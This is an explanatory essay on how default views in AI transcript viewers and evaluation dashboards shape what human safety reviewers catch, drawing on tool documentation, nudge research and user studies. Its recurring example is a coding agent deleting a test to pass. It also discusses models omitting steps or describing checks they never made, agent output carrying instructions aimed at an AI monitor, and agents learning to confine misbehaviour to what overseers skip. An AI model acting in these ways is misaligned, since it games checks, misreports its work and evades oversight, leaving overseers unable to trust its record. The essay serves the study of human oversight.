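# How default dashboard settings shape what AI safety reviewers notice

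## What reviewers see, and what counts as a default

Companies that build AI systems, government institutes and independent testers keep records of what those systems do. Reviewers are the people who read some of these records to find safety problems or tests whose results are invalid. The basic record is the transcript, an ordered account of one run of an AI system. It includes the prompts the system received, the messages and reasoning it wrote, its tool calls (actions it took through software, such as running a command or opening a web page) and whatever the tools sent back. One run can contain thousands of operations, according to Laminar, a company that makes software for reading such records. Nobody reads many runs of that length in raw form, so reviewers use an interface, which hides some of the record when it first opens.

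Reviewers do at least three different jobs. An evaluator reads a model's test runs, perhaps on a few hundred tasks, after a scorer (a program or another model) has marked each run as passed or failed. The evaluator wants to know whether the marks mean what they appear to mean and whether the model did anything alarming during the runs. An analyst reviews alerts from a system in real use. A monitor, which automatically checks the system's activity, raises an alert when something looks wrong, and the analyst decides what deserves action. A developer supervises an agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, and can stop it while it works.

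The evaluator typically starts from an evaluation dashboard, which summarises many runs in scores and charts, and then moves to a transcript viewer, which shows a single run step by step. The analyst starts from an alert queue. The developer may have only the transcript viewer, updating live. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight can halt or change a single output, systemic oversight watches behaviour in bulk and leads to redesign or retraining, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The supervising developer does real-time oversight and the evaluator does something close to systemic oversight, while the kind the analyst does depends on whether the alert arrives in time to stop anything. The difference matters for defaults because a developer with seconds to act has much less chance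 to look for a better view than an evaluator with a week.

### Six stages from event to judgement

Suppose a coding agent, midway through a task, deletes a test that its code could not pass. The deletion has to get through six stages before it can affect anyone's view of the agent.

1. Captured: software makes a record of the event as it happens. On the platform that the company Redpanda sells for running agents, each agent has a recording mode, and the default, as Redpanda's *How Observability Works* explains, is to record everything. This default works in the reviewer's favour.
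2. Stored: the record ends up in a file that a reviewer can open later. Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models, handles every request to the model, but by default it keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model, plus every call that ended in an error. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* guide gives storage cost as the reason. The conversation itself stays in the log.
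3. Selected: the run, and the step within it, come up among those the reviewer looks at. Inspect's terminal command for checking on a running test lists at most 100 samples (single test items) per task. A footer announces the cut.
4. Displayed: the event appears on the screen. Laminar's default view folds each subagent, a second agent to which the first has handed part of the work, into a single card with its instructions and a preview of its last message. If the subagent deleted the test, the deletion sits inside the card until someone opens it.
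5. Noticed: the reviewer's attention lands on it.
6. Judged correctly: the reviewer sees that deleting the test was a way of cheating and not a tidy-up.

Reviewers can miss information even when it is on the screen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing wordy display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries in between, participants missed small errors that had a real impact. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The researchers tested the interface on question-answering tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to safety review, but safety reviewers probably also miss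 some of what is displayed.

The stages multiply. If *p*₁ is the chance that the event gets through capture, *p*₂ the chance that a captured event gets stored, and so on, then

P(caught) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆

If each of six stages lets through 90% of events, only about 53% get through all six. If any stage blocks every event, the overall rate is zero. Training and patience mostly raise the share of events that gets through the last two stages, though a reviewer who knows where to look can also raise it at the third and fourth.

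### A definition, and a hard case for it

A default is the setting that applies when nobody has chosen another. The default view is what a reviewer sees when they first open a tool, before they click, filter or change any settings.

A setting can be a default for a reviewer even if someone else chose it. The author of an Inspect test can attach a view configuration that sets which columns appear in the list of samples, which ones stay hidden and how the rows sort. Everyone who later opens the log gets that arrangement without having chosen it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Task Views* guide calls these settings "defaults, not overrides": the reviewer's own choice comes first, then the author's configuration, then the viewer's built-in arrangement. That ranking suggests a more exact definition than "a setting nobody chose", in which a setting is at its default until the person with the power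 to change it does so. Reviewers can change the columns on their own screens, so the columns are at their default until the reviewer changes them, whoever arranged them first.

A blank on the screen can also result from someone's choice. The operator of a Redpanda agent can switch its recording mode to metadata only, perhaps because the agent handles medical or financial data. Redpanda's *See What Your Agent Did* describes how a tool call then keeps its name, status and duration but loses its arguments and result. A reviewer who needs those has to ask the operator. In Arize's monitoring software, one button can involve both a default and a choice. It takes a reviewer from an automated labelling task to the records the task covered, with the task's date range and filters already applied. Both count as defaults because the reviewer can clear them. But if someone set the task to label only a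 sample of the records, clearing the filters will not produce the missing labels.

In other cases, the data was never captured, so no setting can recover it. Some frameworks for building agents do not emit token counts or tool arguments in a form that Redpanda's transcripts can use. Redpanda also began counting failed tool calls only at a certain point. Its filter for runs with tool errors therefore omits older conversations, even if they contain failures, until they have new activity, which makes those older runs look error-free.

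A model can conceal what it did by leaving a step out of its account of the work or describing a check it never made. The transcript can then mislead reviewers even when every setting is right. An agent's actions can also go unrecorded without any intent on its part. On 28 October 2026, the developers of Inspect fixed a fault that had let agent commands bypass transcript recording.

Laminar's default view leaves out wrapper operations. Its Tree view, which the company describes as "one click away", lists every operation in its place in the hierarchy, including the wrappers. The opening view still counts as a default, because reviewers can change it and the wrapper operations stay off the screen until they do. The definition does not depend on how hard the alternative is to reach, although "hidden" may be too strong a word for operations that a reviewer can bring up in a second.

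How much damage a default does depends on how often people click to see what it hides. If an event shows up only behind a tab, and reviewers open that tab in 95% of reviews, the display stage loses one such event in twenty. If they open it in only 5%, the stage loses nineteen in twenty, even though the click is just as easy.

Text further down the page counts as part of the default view because scrolling changes no setting, so a reviewer who never scrolls that far has failed to notice it. Laminar's viewer saves the view a reviewer picks, so someone who switches views on the first run of a batch still has the new view on the fortieth. That view counts as the reviewer's choice rather than a default, even if they have forgotten choosing it.

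### Inspect's viewer

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops the Inspect framework with Meridian Labs. Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and its log viewer opens in a browser with a summary of results and a list of samples.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Viewer* guide describes three tabs that appear when a reviewer clicks a sample. The messages tab holds the conversation, including tool calls. The scoring tab holds the input, the target answer, the answer the scorer extracted from the model's text, and the explanation for the mark. The metadata tab holds any additional data that the test's tools and other components recorded. In the Institute's example, these are the web addresses that a search tool visited. An evaluator who suspects that a model found the test's answers online would want that list, but could read every message without seeing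 it. Similarly, the messages tab shows the model's answer but not why the scorer marked it wrong. For example, the scorer may have treated "1,242" and "1242.00" as different numbers.

The order of the list also affects what reviewers notice. Evaluators often run each sample several times, and Inspect calls each pass through the set an epoch. By default, the viewer lists all the samples from one epoch before those from the next. With 50 samples and four epochs, the four attempts at the first sample are in rows 1, 51, 101 and 151, so it is hard to spot a model that behaves well three times and badly once. Reviewers can regroup the list by sample, or sort or filter it by score.

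Log levels also affect what reviewers see. Programmers who write a test or a tool can add status messages to the code, each with a severity level. From least to most severe, the levels are debug, trace, http, info, warning, error and critical. By default, Inspect prints messages at warning level and above to the console, the terminal window from which someone launched the test, and records messages at info level and above in the transcript. Messages at the three lowest levels go to neither unless someone changes the defaults. If a search tool logs each query at info level, the queries appear in the transcript but not on the console. If the programmer had logged them at debug level, they would appear in neither place, and no setting in the viewer could recover them afterwards. Log levels apply only to these status messages, not to the model's own messages.

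Some of Inspect's defaults sensibly withhold content. Its terminal commands for looking into a running sample show only metadata for the last 20 events: the event type, timing and tool name. The Institute is concerned that text from the agent under test could carry instructions aimed at whoever reads it, particularly another AI model doing the monitoring. The browser viewer, by contrast, shows model output as formatted text unless someone marks the log as untrusted. It reveals invisible characters and characters that reverse the direction of text only when the log is marked this way. The Institute suggests the untrusted setting for tests of models without safeguards, and many safety reviewers read the logs of those tests.

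These defaults depend on the version of Inspect, so any claim about them needs a version number. The Institute's documentation described the same three tabs, sample order and log levels in November 2026 as it had in May, but the viewer had changed. The latest release in the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) is 0.3.287, of 31 October. Version 0.3.285, released six days earlier, added a tab for recorded terminal sessions and a merged information tab, neither of which appears in that documentation. Since late September, the viewer has also hidden the partial logs of a test that ran in pieces, once a merged log covers them.

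### Sensitivity and criterion

For the last two stages, noticing and judging, the standard tool is signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. It starts from the four things that can happen when a reviewer examines a transcript. Take an invented batch of 200, of which 20 contain a real problem:

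| | Reviewer reports a problem | Reviewer reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem present (20) | Hit: 15 | Miss: 5 |
| No problem (180) | False alarm: 18 | Correct rejection: 162 |

The hit rate *H* is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate *FA* is 18 out of 180, or 10%.

The theory treats the reviewer as someone who forms an impression of how suspicious each transcript looks and reports a problem whenever the impression passes some threshold. Two separate quantities then decide the results. Sensitivity is how far apart the bad and the harmless transcripts look to the reviewer. The criterion is where the reviewer puts the threshold, or in other words how readily the reviewer says "problem". If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, both quantities follow from the two rates, by the formulas that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out:

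*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*FA*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*FA*)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, *d′* is sensitivity and *c* is the criterion. A positive *c* means the reviewer is reluctant to report. The reviewer in the table has *d′* = 1.96 and *c* = 0.30.

A second reviewer, given the same batch, reports 18 of the 20 real problems and 45 of the 180 harmless transcripts. The rates are 90% and 25%, *d′* is again 1.96, and *c* is −0.30. This reviewer is no better than the first at telling real problems from harmless transcripts, but reports on weaker evidence. Plain accuracy is 88.5% for the first reviewer and 76.5% for the second, so an organisation that judged them by accuracy would prefer the one who missed more of the real problems.

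The display alone can shift a reviewer's criterion for rejecting an item. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 4,551 judgements from five language models checking restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. They kept the recommendations and evidence fixed and varied only how detailed an account of the supposed checking came with each recommendation, and whether each customer review named its restaurant. The models caught 99.3% of the errors with no account and 100% with the most elaborate one. But as the account grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Naming the restaurant on each review greatly reduced these false alarms but did not eliminate them, and the judgements of two frontier models hardly changed. The researchers compare the unnamed reviews to a dashboard that gathers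 every complaint about price into one panel and loses track of which restaurant each concerned. The experiment tested models rather than people, and the evidence of each error was always in view, so the results concern judgement and do not cover errors that a display leaves out.

When the display does leave them out, the reviewer's measured performance falls. If the first reviewer never opens the tab that holds the telling step in half of the 20 bad transcripts, those ten look like any harmless transcript, and the reviewer reports them at the false-alarm rate of 10%. The overall hit rate falls to ½ × 75% + ½ × 10% = 42.5%, while the false-alarm rate stays the same. As a result, *d′* drops from 1.96 to 1.09 and *c* rises from 0.30 to 0.74. The reviewer is working exactly as before but now scores as less perceptive and more reluctant to report problems, and more training would not reveal the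 ten hidden steps.

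## Do reviewers keep the settings they are given?

The reviewer in that example lost hits by leaving a tab shut in half of the bad transcripts. Whether real reviewers do this is an empirical question, and the argument that defaults matter depends on the answer. The argument runs:

1. The default view displays only part of the record.
2. Reviewers do most of their work in the default view.
3. Reviewers are less likely to notice a problem if the evidence for it lies outside the view they are using.
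4. So a different default view would lead them to find different problems.

Anyone can check the first premise by opening the tool or reading its manual, and for Inspect and Laminar the documentation is enough. Checking the second requires usage logs that show how often reviewers open a tab, expand a step or clear a filter. Checking the third requires an experiment in which two groups read the same transcripts, with the step that reveals the problem expanded for one group and collapsed for the other. Researchers could also test the conclusion directly by randomly assigning each reviewer one of two default views, leaving everyone free to change it, and comparing the problems they report. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on professional AI safety reviewers, so the argument has to rely on evidence about other people.

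Some arithmetic shows which numbers matter:

share of problems lost = *q* × *k* × *n*

Here *q* is the share of problems whose evidence appears only outside the default view. Among those problems, *k* is the share for which the reviewer stays in the default view, and *n* is the chance that the reviewer would have caught the problem if the evidence had been on the screen. If *q*, *k* and *n* are 30%, 80% and 70% (invented values), reviewers miss about 17% of all problems because of the default.

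The formula counts only losses. Showing everything would restore the hidden evidence but add clutter, and people using the wordy display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* missed small errors that were on the screen. The conclusion therefore uses the phrase "different problems" rather than "fewer problems".

### Research on defaults

Most of the evidence on whether people stay with a default comes from shoppers, savers and patients. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, cites a well-known finding that 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when the employer enrolled them by default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up.

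*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets from 55 studies, with 73,675 participants. Each study compared an opt-out default, in which people get the option unless they decline it, with an opt-in default. On average, the opt-out default moved choices towards the preselected option by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The effect varied widely, and chance differences between samples explained only about 2% of the variation. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, ten were not significant and two were significantly negative.

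We can't tell from a 27-point gap how many people keep a default. Suppose a transcript viewer can open with tool outputs unfolded or folded, and the share of reviewers who read the outputs is 27 points higher when they start unfolded. That share could be 95% when the outputs start unfolded and 68% when they start folded, or it could be 40% and 13%. The default effect is the same in both cases, but *k* for the folded view, the share of reviewers who leave the outputs folded, is 32% in the first and 87% in the second.

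Jachimowicz and colleagues also tested three explanations for default effects. People may stay with a default because changing it takes effort, because they read it as a recommendation, or because it becomes the reference point against which they judge the alternatives. Two trained coders rated how likely each study's design was to trigger each mechanism. Defaults had larger effects where the design suggested a recommendation or a reference point, although the reference-point result was only marginally significant in a stricter analysis. Effort made no detectable difference, but the studies seldom varied it as much as real institutions do. Chile, for example, went from letting people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box to requiring a notarised statement.

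All three explanations could apply to a log viewer. When an Inspect test's author chooses which columns appear, a reviewer may reasonably assume those are the ones worth reading. Someone who has read forty transcripts with the tool outputs folded may come to find the unfolded version cluttered. Changing the view takes little effort in a viewer like Laminar's, which saves the reviewer's choice, but the effort adds up in a tool where reviewers must unfold each step separately. If the recommendation explanation is right, making the alternative view easier to reach may do less than telling reviewers that nobody chose the opening view with their task in mind.

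### The dispute over publication bias

Studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that find nothing, so averages of published results tend to be too high. This problem is central to a dispute about nudges, such as defaults, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option available. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 450 results and found an average effect of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. The average for defaults was higher, at 0.62. Mertens and colleagues found signs of publication bias but judged it to be moderate.

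Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data by averaging over several statistical models of publication bias. The estimated overall effect fell to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults and other changes, such as altering the range of options, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43. The data were about equally likely whether or not these nudges had an average effect. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for this group rose to 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely if there was an average effect as if there was none. Their evidence is therefore inconclusive for the group that includes defaults, although the paper's title refers to nudges as a whole.

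In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three corrections to the Mertens data and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They still considered large and consistent effects plausible for defaults, but their source was the paper by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so this exception adds no independent evidence.

Trim and fill, one of the three corrections, gives a better reason to treat defaults separately. It estimates which results are missing from a lopsided collection and adds them back. It cut the average for nudges in general to 0.08, but when Jachimowicz and colleagues applied it to studies of defaults alone, the average rose from 0.68 to 0.80. They advise caution about their bias checks because the results vary so much, but the default studies do not show the lopsidedness that lowered the wider average.

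Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the near-zero averages. The corrected models assume true effects are spread symmetrically around their mean, so they imply many unpublished negative results to balance the positive ones. If most nudges instead have small positive effects and a few have large ones, the published record could look much the same even if few results were missing. Even in the critics' own models, the nudges that work in the intended direction average 0.26 to 0.44. The collection is also very mixed. Its largest effect, a *d* of 3.08, comes from a cafeteria where people ate more when the staff served bigger portions.

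The variation in effects matters more than the average to someone choosing the opening view of a transcript viewer. Defaults can have large effects, but neither 0.68 nor 0.12 predicts how a particular default will affect safety reviewers.

### Defaults in hospital software

Doctors who use hospital record systems are a closer comparison. They are trained professionals who use the same software every day, and their mistakes can harm patients. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (2023), a systematic review, covers nine changes to default options for ordering drugs, fluids and tests, and the studies reported an improvement every time. In one study, a hospital wanted doctors to order a platelet count after a blood transfusion. They did so for 7% of patients before the hospital changed the default and for 59.4% afterwards. When the researchers reversed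 the change to check that the default was responsible, the figure fell to 7.5%.

The doctors stopped ordering the test once the software stopped prompting it, which makes the earlier rise hard to attribute to some other change at the hospital. The reversal also suggests that the new default taught them nothing lasting. Three of the studies followed doctors for a year or more and found that the effect persisted while the default stayed in place. The evidence is weaker than nine successes out of nine might suggest, because the reviewers rated three studies at serious risk of bias and could not assess two others.

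An ordering default also fills in part of the doctor's decision, while a display default only changes what a reviewer has to work with. Accepting a preselected test is itself the decision that researchers count, but a safety reviewer who accepts a folded transcript still has to decide whether the run contains a problem, and may unfold it first. There seems to be no published count of how often doctors, security analysts or AI safety reviewers change their software's display settings, and the second premise depends on that number.

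### Do experts override the defaults?

One objection is that expert reviewers differ from employees filling in a pension form because they use the same tool every day and have good reason to learn it. They can choose their own columns and read the whole record when a run looks odd. If they do this reliably, *k* will be low for the transcripts that contain problems, even if they skim hundreds of harmless ones in the default view.

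*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) provides some evidence on this. In July and August 2025, the researchers interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each about what they did before, during and after an agent's work. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, on separate teams. The researchers chose heavy users. Of the 17, 12 used agents every day and 13 had at least seven years' programming experience. If experts customise their tools, we would expect these developers to do so.

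Seventeen interviews show that experienced users do not all customise their tools, and that some are not in a position to. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another described a file of standing instructions as the most important asset in the project. A third used the default mode and said, "I have not messed around with the configurations too much". A fourth had little to configure because another team had set up the agent. Seventeen interviews are too few to estimate how many users keep the defaults, and these settings mostly controlled what the agent could do, not what the developer saw.

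The developers also examined the record less than the objection implies. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never set out to read its reasoning. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers watched little because they had split the work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. If so, people supervising longer runs may behave differently.

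When the developers checked finished work, they relied on four shortcuts. They assumed the agent had done what its plan described. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries, explanations and outputs for anything that looked wrong. And in unfamiliar territory they tended to trust the agent, an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit".

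The objection holds for some people. Another developer read and approved every line of the agent's code, because colleagues made decisions that relied on someone knowing exactly how it worked. Safety reviewers may be more like this developer than the others, since finding problems is their job and not a chore they must get through to finish a product. They may also have more time.

But opening the full record when suspicious only helps if something in the default view raises suspicion. When the coding agent deleted a test, the remaining tests passed, and the plan may not have mentioned the deletion. The run may also have taken no longer than usual. An expert who opens the full record whenever something looks wrong would have no reason to open this one. So expertise probably lowers *k* a lot for problems that leave some sign in the default view, but much less for those that don't.

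### Who the view is built for

We have so far taken the contents of the default view as given. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers build agent systems to "surface their own processing on their own terms". The user gets a long, fast stream of reasoning, tool calls and plans, scattered across components that can change or disappear. To oversee the agent, the user must keep track of its goals, its current state and what it has already done, and in their view current interfaces do not support this work.

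This is a position paper with no new data. It draws on the interviews with the 17 developers, and Samir Passi is an author of both papers, so the two are not independent evidence. Its complaint concerns products in which the user and the overseer are the same person, such as coding agents. It applies less to Inspect's viewer, which serves people who test models.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could increase *q*, the share of problems visible only outside the default view. If a company trains its agents on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the training will favour confident summaries that leave out awkward details. An agent that could predict what its overseer was unlikely to inspect could also confine its misbehaviour to those places, and a default view shared by thousands of users would make that prediction easier. Neither process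 requires anyone to intend it. The paper presents the feedback loop as a risk and does not show it happening.

They partly agree with the reply that better tools will solve the problem, but they argue that no interface can remove the fatigue of approving an agent's requests for hours. They also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI. A vendor that chose its default settings by user satisfaction could therefore end up with settings that people like but that make them worse overseers.

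### How far the argument holds

The premise that default views omit part of the record is the only one supported by direct evidence about reviewers' tools. The premise that reviewers miss what the default view omits is nearly self-evident when the evidence of a problem appears nowhere else, since they can't notice a step that isn't shown. When other clues exist, it is unknown how much they miss.

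The premise that reviewers mostly stay in the default view is inferred from the behavior of pension savers, hospital doctors and a small group of developers. It probably holds when reviewers make a routine pass through several hundred transcripts, but probably not when they start from a specific complaint. Defaults therefore likely change which problems reviewers find, but nobody can yet say by how much.

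An organisation could narrow the gap by logging clicks in its own viewer to see how often reviewers leave the default view. That figure would be an average over all transcripts, most of them harmless. To measure *k*, the organisation would also need to know which transcripts contained problems that the default view did not show.

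## Folded steps and summaries

A reviewer is more likely to leave the default view if something in it looks wrong, but transcript viewers often remove the details that would look wrong. They shorten transcripts in four main ways. Each would hide a different part of the earlier example of a coding agent deleting a test its code could not pass.

A viewer can fold tool calls into a line such as "Ran 6 commands". The reviewer can click to see the deletion, but the line looks the same as it would for six harmless commands. A viewer can also replace a group of steps with a summary, often written by a model. A summary such as "Fixed the failing tests" makes the deletion sound like good work.

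A third method is to cut long text, and the position of the cut determines what is lost. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic changed the notices that its coding agent, Claude Code, gives the model about commands running in the background. If a command is longer than 1,000 characters, the notice now includes only its start and end, so it would omit a deletion in the middle. The change is meant to save space in the model's context, the text it can take in at once. Human readers face the same problem. In February 2026, one developer complained that Claude Code's detailed view expanded only the last four messages and hid the rest until the user pressed a second key.

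If the dashboard hides only the model's written reasoning, the reviewer can still see the deletion but not the passage in which the model may have written that the test was in its way. The reviewer then has less evidence for judging whether the deletion was cheating.

### "Read 3 files"

Claude Code runs in a text-only terminal and used to list the files the agent read and the patterns it searched for. Version 2.1.20 replaced these lists with counts, such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern". Developers objected, and in February 2026 the dispute reached the forum Hacker News, where Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, explained the change.

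Cherny gave the volume of output as the reason for the condensed view. When Anthropic released Claude Code about a year earlier, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February it often ran for minutes or hours, sometimes days, and its output could overwhelm a terminal. Anthropic's staff tried the condensed view for more than a month before its release, and according to Cherny most users preferred it. Cherny also said that runs were becoming "more correct on average". That improvement is a good reason to show less to someone who mainly wants the work done, but a weaker reason to show less to a safety reviewer, who is looking for the exceptions.

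Many developers had used the file names to steer the agent. One, a chief technology officer, said that files containing the word "payment" can belong to unrelated parts of a business, and that developers could tell from the names in the first few seconds whether Claude was looking in the right part. Others asked how the number of files was supposed to help them. Cherny replied that the team did not want to hide everything because users should still understand what the model was doing, but that it might hide more as models improved.

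The critics have the stronger argument. A count shows how many files the agent read but not which ones, so three ordinary source files and three files of passwords produce the same line. The names also take up little room. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, the page for an unofficial patch, describes how the names appeared while the agent was working and disappeared when the row collapsed, so the software already had them. The patch puts up to three names back on the line. For longer lists, it prints the name of the last file and the number of others. Without the patch, someone scrolling back later would not see that the agent had opened a password file, though a developer watching live might have.

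A developer who uses a screen reader, software that reads text aloud, had a more serious complaint. Sighted users can skim a long display, but this developer had to listen to every line in order. The change had removed the only level of detail the developer could use, leaving a choice between a count with no names and a mode that also included the agent's reasoning and the full contents of files.

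Anthropic responded by changing that mode, which it calls verbose mode. It now shows the file paths, but users must press a key combination to see the reasoning, subagent output and messages from hooks (scripts that users set to run at certain points). The change gave many of the critics the level of detail they wanted, but people who had relied on verbose mode to see everything now saw less. Cherny conceded that the team probably should have renamed the mode. A reviewer who had switched it on months earlier would have kept the setting but seen less of the record. By the definition used so far, verbose mode was still that reviewer's own choice, even though the vendor had changed what it showed.

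In a later release, Anthropic made the verbose setting persist once chosen and gave it the same order of precedence as other settings, so other people can now choose it for the reviewer through project files or company policy. Some material stays hidden whatever the reviewer prefers. According to Anthropic's release notes from August 2026, people following a session remotely could watch the tool calls of a subagent running in the foreground, but saw only a status for subagents running in the background, which is the default.

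Neither side of the dispute measured whether people caught fewer mistakes with the counts. Anthropic published no figures to support its claim about what most users preferred, and the users who complained on a forum are not a random sample.

### Missing reasoning

In the same month, Anthropic introduced a setting that hid Claude's reasoning from the Claude Code interface. Cherny said that most people did not look at the reasoning, and that hiding it made responses faster because the system no longer had to prepare summaries. Cherny also said that the setting changed only the interface and did not affect how the model reasoned. Users could restore the summaries with another setting.

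The setting also affected what Claude Code saved on users' computers. By April, users were complaining that Claude's work had got worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported on a widely shared GitHub post by a senior director at the chipmaker AMD. The post, *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, drew on an analysis of stored transcripts. One finding was that the depth of the model's thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February.

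Cherny answered that transcripts stored on a user's computer contain no raw reasoning when the setting is on, "which is likely influencing the analysis". He suggested that Claude, which had helped with the analysis, might have taken the missing reasoning as a sign that the model had not reasoned.

Someone posting as the analysis's author replied that the decline had begun before the reasoning disappeared, and cited evidence that did not depend on the reasoning, such as a shift in how much the agent read for each edit. Few users could check this against their own records, because Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a few weeks unless the user changes another default.

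The complaints had some basis. Cherny acknowledged that on 9 February the newest model began adjusting its own thinking time, and that on 3 March Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) later traced the complaints to three product changes, one of which dropped earlier reasoning. The users may have been right that something had changed, but transcripts without reasoning were poor evidence of how much, and the 67% figure remains in dispute.

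A blank where the reasoning should be can mean that the model did not reason, that the viewer hid the reasoning, or that the software never stored it. A reviewer who cannot tell these apart may draw a conclusion about the model from a software setting. In April 2026, Inspect Scout's developers made the transcript analysis tool distinguish between full, summarised and redacted reasoning. The label keeps a scanner or a person from mistaking redacted reasoning for no reasoning, though it does not restore the missing text.

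Developers who wanted the reasoning back described uses that come close to safety monitoring. One had often seen the model write that it needed to look at several things to understand a problem and then not look at them. The final answer alone would not have shown this. Another ran scripts that interrupted unsupervised agents when certain words appeared in their reasoning, such as "pragmatic", which in this developer's experience signaled a shortcut. If the reasoning disappears, such a script raises no alerts, and the developer can't tell from the lack of alerts whether the agents have stopped taking shortcuts.

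Some people in the same discussion replied that a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. This is a reason not to take the reasoning at face value, but a much weaker reason to hide it, because reasoning that reveals a problem only some of the time is still more useful to reviewers than none.

### Three studies of people checking an agent

The Claude Code disputes produced many opinions about shorter displays but no measurements. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports measurements from three studies of twelve people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The standard display lists the agent's plan and every action, with screenshots, and lets users collapse each group of actions into a summary.

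In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so they had to divide their attention. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result: one of nine pizza orders, five of ten searches for tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log that did not match the shopping cart.

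The aquarium task shows that people can miss a small guess even when they have every step in front of them. In six of the runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed, one after Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

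The study tested only one display, so it cannot show how many of these errors people would have caught with a shorter list. Participants did complain that the reasoning text and screenshots were long and repetitive, and that it was hard to find their place again after looking away.

The second study compared three shorter views of finished runs. The flowchart view showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation view gave a short written justification of the answer, with phrases that linked to screenshots. The specification view listed the requirements for a correct answer, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, without describing the process. The full record was available beside all three. With each view, participants judged whether three of the agent's answers were correct, and two of the three were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published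 percentages.

| View | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 427 s | 92% (11 of 12) | 320 s |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 294 s | 83% (10 of 12) | 574 s |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 542 s | 100% (12 of 12) | 492 s |

The best and worst views differ by six judgements out of 23. Each view also had its own tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. For some tasks, the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement, so the second column counts people who gave that answer as well as those who identified an error. Eight of the twelve participants had taken part in the first study and already knew the interface.

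Six participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart makes that mistake easy because it shows a sensible sequence of actions but not how well the agent carried out each one. For example, a box labeled "Searched the museum's website" looks the same whether the agent read the right page or the wrong one.

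Participants may have caught more errors with the specification view partly because it was unsatisfying. They found it hard to follow the process from a list of requirements, and they went back to the full record eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation view. They also spent longer on the specification view. If so, a default summary that answers every question could lead reviewers to miss errors, because it gives them no reason to open the record. The study was too small to separate this explanation from the others.

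On average, participants ranked the full Magentic-UI display last of the four for overall preference, but those who also ranked the displays for checking put it first on that measure. This fits the earlier worry about vendors choosing defaults by user satisfaction.

For the third study, the researchers recruited twelve new people and compared the full display with the interface described earlier, which spells out requirements and assumptions. That interface kept the whole record, added highlighted passages and a short summary, and marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. With each display, each participant judged four answers, two of which were wrong. The study therefore tested the effect of adding guidance to a full record, not the effect of folding steps.

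Accuracy rose from 73% with the old display to 77% with the new one. The researchers report this difference as a Hedges' *g* of 0.18 (95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94), where *g* is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, a hit rate of 54%, so the new display would not have helped a safety reviewer who cares most about misses. The whole improvement came from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the old display and none with the new, lowering the false-alarm rate from 8% to zero.

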